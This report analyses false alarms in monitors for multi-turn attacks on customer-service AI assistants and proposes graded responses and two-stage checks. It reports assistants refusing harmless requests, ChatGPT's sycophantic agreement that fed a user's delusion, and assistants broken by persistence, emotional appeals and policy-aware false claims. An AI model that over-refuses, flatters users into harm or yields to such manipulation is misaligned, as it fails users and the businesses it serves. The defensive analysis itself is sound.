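In practice, a monitor's mistakes are not independent across turns. If it misreads a customer's vocabulary at turn 3, it will probably do so again at turn 4, so the false alarms cluster in fewer conversations. In the extreme case, the monitor would flag the same 0.5% of customers at every turn and nobody else. The share of customers falsely flagged over 20 turns will usually lie between 0.5% and 9.5%, and an operator can find it only by running the monitor over whole conversations.

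Much of the harm from false alarms falls on customers with complicated problems, whose conversations tend to be longer. Suppose 90% of a shop's conversations last 4 turns and 10% last 20. If every turn has the same small, independent chance of raising a false alarm, the long conversations would produce about 35% of the false alarms.

To keep the false alarm rate for a 20-turn conversation at 0.5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 0.025% of turns. That usually requires a much higher threshold, which causes the monitor to miss more attacks. Alternatively, the monitor could require evidence from several turns before it raises an alarm, as a running score does.

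### Which customers look like attackers?

Hu and colleagues' training data includes 4,657 examples of "refusal persistence", an attack in which the attacker responds to a refusal by making the same request from other angles, including bureaucratic language, hypothetical cases and emotional appeals. A customer who has been refused a refund may do the same. They might quote consumer protection law, ask what would happen if the item were faulty, and then mention that they can't afford to lose the money. The requests in Hu and colleagues' data are for harmful things, which gives the detector another clue, but honest and dishonest customers both want a refund, so what they ask for doesn't help the detector tell them apart.

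The signs of manipulation that Miah and colleagues taught TRACE to look for raise a similar problem. One is emotional pressure, which the customer with the coffee grinder shows at turn 2 by mentioning a hospital stay. Others are building rapport, as a friendly customer does, and using earlier replies to keep pushing after a refusal, as a persistent complainant does.

People with long technical problems can also look suspicious. Someone trying to get a home router working may ask 25 questions, each more specific than the last, and end up asking about passwords, open ports and how to turn off a security feature. As in an attack, the conversation gets longer and more detailed because each answer makes the next question possible.

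Help desks see all of these customers regularly, because people arrive there when something has gone wrong. Such customers are much rarer in the public chat collections that researchers use as harmless examples. A false-positive rate measured on one of those collections may therefore be lower than the rate a shop would see, even if the test was otherwise fair.

### What happens to people flagged by mistake

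The clearest accounts come from software developers, whose ordinary work can resemble preparation for a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "created friction for good-faith work," and that the company's monitors may affect developers while they are being calibrated. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, writes that users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex have reported dozens of false alarms. When the monitor flagged a request, Codex sent it to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at hacking. These reports show that the problem exists, but we can't calculate a false alarm rate without knowing the number of harmless requests.

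An alarm about one user can also affect others. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily suspend a whole organization's access to certain models if the organization doesn't send a separate identifier for each end user. If it does, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The rule covers models that OpenAI rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks, which a shop may not need. But any business that builds on another company's model should find out whether an alarm about one customer could cut off all the others.

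The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints from ordinary users that Google's Gemini app blocked harmless fiction and a question about converting a document. Some users also reported losing whole conversations. The app's rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 after an update in August. This is weak evidence, since the site is anonymous, annoyed users are more likely to leave reviews, and the update may have changed things other than the filters.

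Good public figures are hard to find on how many of a shop's customers give up after a mistaken block, and on how much it costs to have staff check alarms. The cost of checking can be roughly estimated. If a member of staff needs three minutes for each of the 2,889 daily alarms, checking them takes 144 hours, or the full working day of 18 people. At $25 an hour, this costs about $3,600 a day, or $39 for each attack caught. That would be a low price for stopping a weapon, but it might be more than the shop loses on a typical wrongful refund.

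### Does evidence about dangerous content apply to refunds?

Most research on gradual erosion concerns weapons, hacking and other dangerous subjects. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested business rules instead. They adapted an existing test of customer service assistants so that every simulated customer wants something the policy forbids, such as canceling a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation. An attempt counts as successful only if the assistant carries out the forbidden action.

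In the airline part of the test, GPT-4o played both the assistant and the customer. There were 20 scenarios, with four attempts at each.

| Customer's approach | Success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asks without any strategy | 42.5% | 60% |
| Uses a well-known general jailbreak | 35.0% | 50% |
| Keeps insisting | 47.5% | 65% |
| Tries to override the assistant's instructions | 47.5% | 70% |
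| Appeals to emotion | 50.0% | 65% |
| Plans the conversation around the policy | 70.0% | 85% |

The first row is the most important for a shop. A customer with no strategy got the forbidden result in 34 of 80 attempts, so the assistant often broke the rules without much pressure. A monitor that looks for signs of an attacker would detect little in those conversations. Insisting succeeded only four more times than simply asking, which could easily be chance.

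The general jailbreak did worse than simply asking, perhaps because safety training doesn't forbid canceling a ticket. Knowing the policy worked best. The attacking software read it first, then planned which facts to leave out and which false claims to make, for example about insurance. Nakash and colleagues also found that a claim the assistant had rejected often succeeded when the customer raised it again later. A firm refusal, though, usually ended the attack.

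A text monitor would struggle to detect a false claim about insurance, because a customer who has insurance would write the same sentence. The airline's booking system can show who has insurance, so checking the record would be fairer than trying to judge the customer's tone more accurately.

The assistants followed a simpler rule much more reliably. In the retail part, they had to verify the customer's identity before any sensitive action. GPT-4o never broke this rule for customers without a strategy and broke it in 2.5% of attempts by customers with one. Qwen2.5-70B broke it in 18.3% and 31.7% of attempts, respectively. The two parts used different tasks, so we can't be sure the rule's simplicity explains the difference.

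The team also tested reminders, which earlier studies had tried mostly against drift that occurs without an attacker. Repeating the policy before every reply lowered the attacker's success rate, and repeating only the relevant passages worked better. But given four attempts at each task, the planning attacker still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the best reminder. This attacker adjusted to the assistant's replies within a conversation but didn't learn from one conversation to the next.

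These models are old, and current assistants may follow policies much more reliably. The percentages also come from only 20 airline scenarios, and the attacker had full access to the policy. Still, the test is good reason not to assume that a monitor that catches weapons requests will protect a refund rule. Even a monitor given the rule and the order details needs a threshold based on real complaints.

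A service that could help with weapons may reasonably accept many more false alarms than a shop should, because nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. A shop can often reverse a mistaken refund or absorb the loss.

### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

An alarm doesn't have to lead to a refusal. The responses below are ordered roughly from least to most harmful if the alarm is false.

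| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Effect on a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm silently | None that the customer notices, though staff may read the chat | None at first, but the log may reveal a pattern |
| Remind the assistant of the rules | Perhaps a stiffer reply | Can correct drift, but helps less against a determined attacker |
| Ask a clarifying question | One more message to write | Gives the shop a fact to check |
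| Switch to a stricter model | A delay, or a worse answer if the new model is weaker | May refuse what the first model would have granted |
| Hand over to a person | A wait, while the shop pays for staff time | A person can check the records or approve a real exception |
| Block the reply | No help with this request | Prevents this reply, but not another attempt |
| End the chat | Loss of the conversation, and perhaps of the customer | Stops this chat, but not a new one |

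Of the possible responses to a false alarm, handing the customer over to a person is the hardest to assess, because some customers would be delighted to reach a person while others would wait an hour to hear the same answer.

The base rate gives a rough test for choosing among these responses. In the example, there are about 30 false alarms for each attack caught, so a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real attack is more than 30 times the cost of using it on an honest customer. Suppose a clarifying question takes 10 cents' worth of a customer's time. It must prevent a loss of more than about $3, so it is easily justified for a coffee grinder. If ending the chat costs the shop $20 in future business, it must prevent a loss of more than $600. If the response stops only half of the real attacks, both minimums double.

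By the same test, several weak responses can be better than one strong one. After a first alarm, the assistant could ask for the order number. If the record contradicts the customer, the shop has much stronger evidence than the original alarm and can justify a firmer response.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI respond

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature that lets Claude end conversations in Anthropic's consumer apps. Claude should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks. Anthropic tells Claude not to end conversations with people who may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The company developed the feature mainly in case Claude has welfare that matters morally, but says it is also relevant to safeguards more broadly.

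When Claude ends a conversation, the user can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Mistakes therefore do much less damage, because nobody permanently loses a long piece of work. But an attacker can go back in the same way, as in the live test of TurnGate, so ending the conversation gives less protection.

OpenAI more often sends the conversation to another model or another check. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Simon Willison that the switch is temporary and applies to single messages, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. Some users evidently found it a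 real drawback to have the model changed in the middle of an emotional conversation, even though the new model was meant to be more careful.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an extra check on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. The user sees a notice that the check may take time. The reply continues if it is safe. Otherwise, the user is told that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user can retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says this option never switches models without the user's knowledge, and that the notice alone doesn't mean the user broke a rule.

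This is gentler than an immediate refusal, because a false alarm at the first stage only delays the response. But after many risky-looking requests, the check can temporarily apply to everything the account sends, so a security researcher could wait longer for help with a dinner recipe because of last week's work. Reporting a mistake doesn't lift the check right away.

### How TRACE chooses what to do

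TRACE (Miah et al., August 2026) has the assistant choose its response as part of its own reasoning, based on a 1-to-5 risk score. At a score of 3, the assistant gives a cautious answer that still helps but leaves out details that could be dangerous. In the refund case, a cautious answer might express sympathy, repeat the 30-day rule and offer a repair.

The training penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. In the second of its two stages, the model gets 1 point for the right risk score. It loses 0.4 points if its score is one too low and 0.2 if it is one too high, because missing an attack is more dangerous than being a little too careful. It loses a full point if the score is off by two or more in either direction. A separate reward, with more weight, covers the reply. Under that reward, refusing a request that should get a normal or cautious answer brings the same maximum penalty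 as giving harmful content.

Miah and colleagues tested the result against seven kinds of multi-turn attack. They also measured how often it fully answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Average attack success | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without a defense | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE after the first training stage | 29.0% | 90.1% |
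| TRACE after both stages | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR, another model trained to reason about safety, stopped more than half of the attacks but failed to fully answer nearly half of the harmless requests. TRACE stopped more attacks with no measurable loss of helpfulness. Its second training stage halved the attack success rate and recovered the helpfulness lost in the first. TRACE did somewhat worse against the two of the seven attacks whose types it hadn't trained on, which succeeded about 20% of the time. The same training lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

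TRACE also changed its response as the evidence grew. In the attacks, it answered normally 97% of the time at turn 1 and refused 76% of the time by turn 7. It almost never found signs of manipulation in ordinary conversations.

The helpfulness figures come from 2,327 single prompts, so they don't measure how TRACE would treat a customer who has complained for 15 turns, although the training did include harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. TRACE also has no information about a shop's policy, and an operator needs access to the model's weights to train TRACE.

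TRACE's reasoning adds tokens even when nothing is wrong, averaging 251 extra per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 in attacks. A service that handles 100,000 five-turn conversations a day would generate at least 125 million extra tokens daily, almost all of them in conversations with honest customers.

### An alarm that nobody acts on

A false alarm can hurt a customer, and a correct alarm doesn't help if it leads to no action. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks in a delusion for weeks, and his case illustrates the second problem. Adler tested OpenAI's own classifiers on the conversation. OpenAI had developed them with MIT researchers to measure behavior such as excessive agreement, and had released them publicly.

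TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler got these figures by running classifiers afterward, so they were not live alarms that OpenAI ignored. It is unclear whether OpenAI was using any such classifiers on ChatGPT at the time, and the company had not said it was (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

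The percentages are striking, but we don't know how often the same classifiers would flag ordinary conversations. ChatGPT was unusually agreeable in that period, so many people discussing a holiday or a business idea may have received messages the classifiers would count as unwavering agreement. An alarm after the first such message would probably have interrupted a huge number of harmless chats. A rule that required, say, 50 flagged messages out of 60 would have been much more selective and could still have triggered early in a conversation that lasted more than 300 hours.

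Staff had time to read this conversation and decide what to do, unlike in an attack that succeeds within five turns. But when Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, he received advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him, then a general message about AI mistakes. An operator that plans to send alarms to people therefore has to give those people the training and authority to respond.

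OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure measures the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether alarms now reach someone who can act on them.

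### A two-stage design

An operator can reduce false alarms and use less computing power by screening conversations with a lightweight, sensitive monitor, then running a slower, more precise check on only those it flags. Anthropic's staged classifiers follow the same principle. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations. The second stage then confirms 95% of the flagged attacks and 1% of the flagged harmless conversations.

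| | Attacks | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 100 | 99,900 |
| After the first stage | 95 | 4,995 |
| After the second stage | 90 | 50 |

About 64% of the final alarms are correct, compared with 3% for the single monitor, and the two designs catch almost the same number of attacks. At three minutes per alarm, staff can check all 140 in seven hours. If the second check costs 50 times as much as the first, the whole system costs about 7% as much as running the second check on everything.

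The result depends heavily on the 1%. The 4,995 harmless conversations that reach the second stage are not typical, because they are the ones that looked most like attacks. A second model that reads the same text may well make the same mistakes. If it wrongly confirms 10% of them, there are 500 false alarms and only 15% of all alarms are correct. For example, TurnGate interrupted 16.6% of harmless dialogues on subjects close to those of its attacks. An operator should therefore measure the second stage on conversations that the first has already flagged, rather than multiply two published rates.

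The best way to keep the second stage from repeating the first stage's mistakes is to give it different evidence. For a shop, that evidence is the order record and the exact refund rule, which the first stage doesn't need.

Missed attacks are harder to measure. In this example, about 10 attacks a day get through, hidden among almost 100,000 other conversations. An employee who read 1,000 of those at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. The shop would do better to run its own test attacks and count how many raise an alarm.

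In the refund case, the first stage could be a small model that reads each drafted reply and flags any that mentions an exception, promises money or starts a refund. It would flag many correct replies, but that is acceptable because the customer never sees these alarms. At turn 5, it would flag the draft that says staff sometimes take special circumstances into account. The second stage would compare the draft with the shop's rules, find no such exception, and have the assistant write a new reply that states the rule and offers to transfer the customer to staff.

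If an unauthorized refund still reaches turn 8, the second stage checks the delivery date and holds the payment. A customer within the 30 days gets the refund after a short pause.
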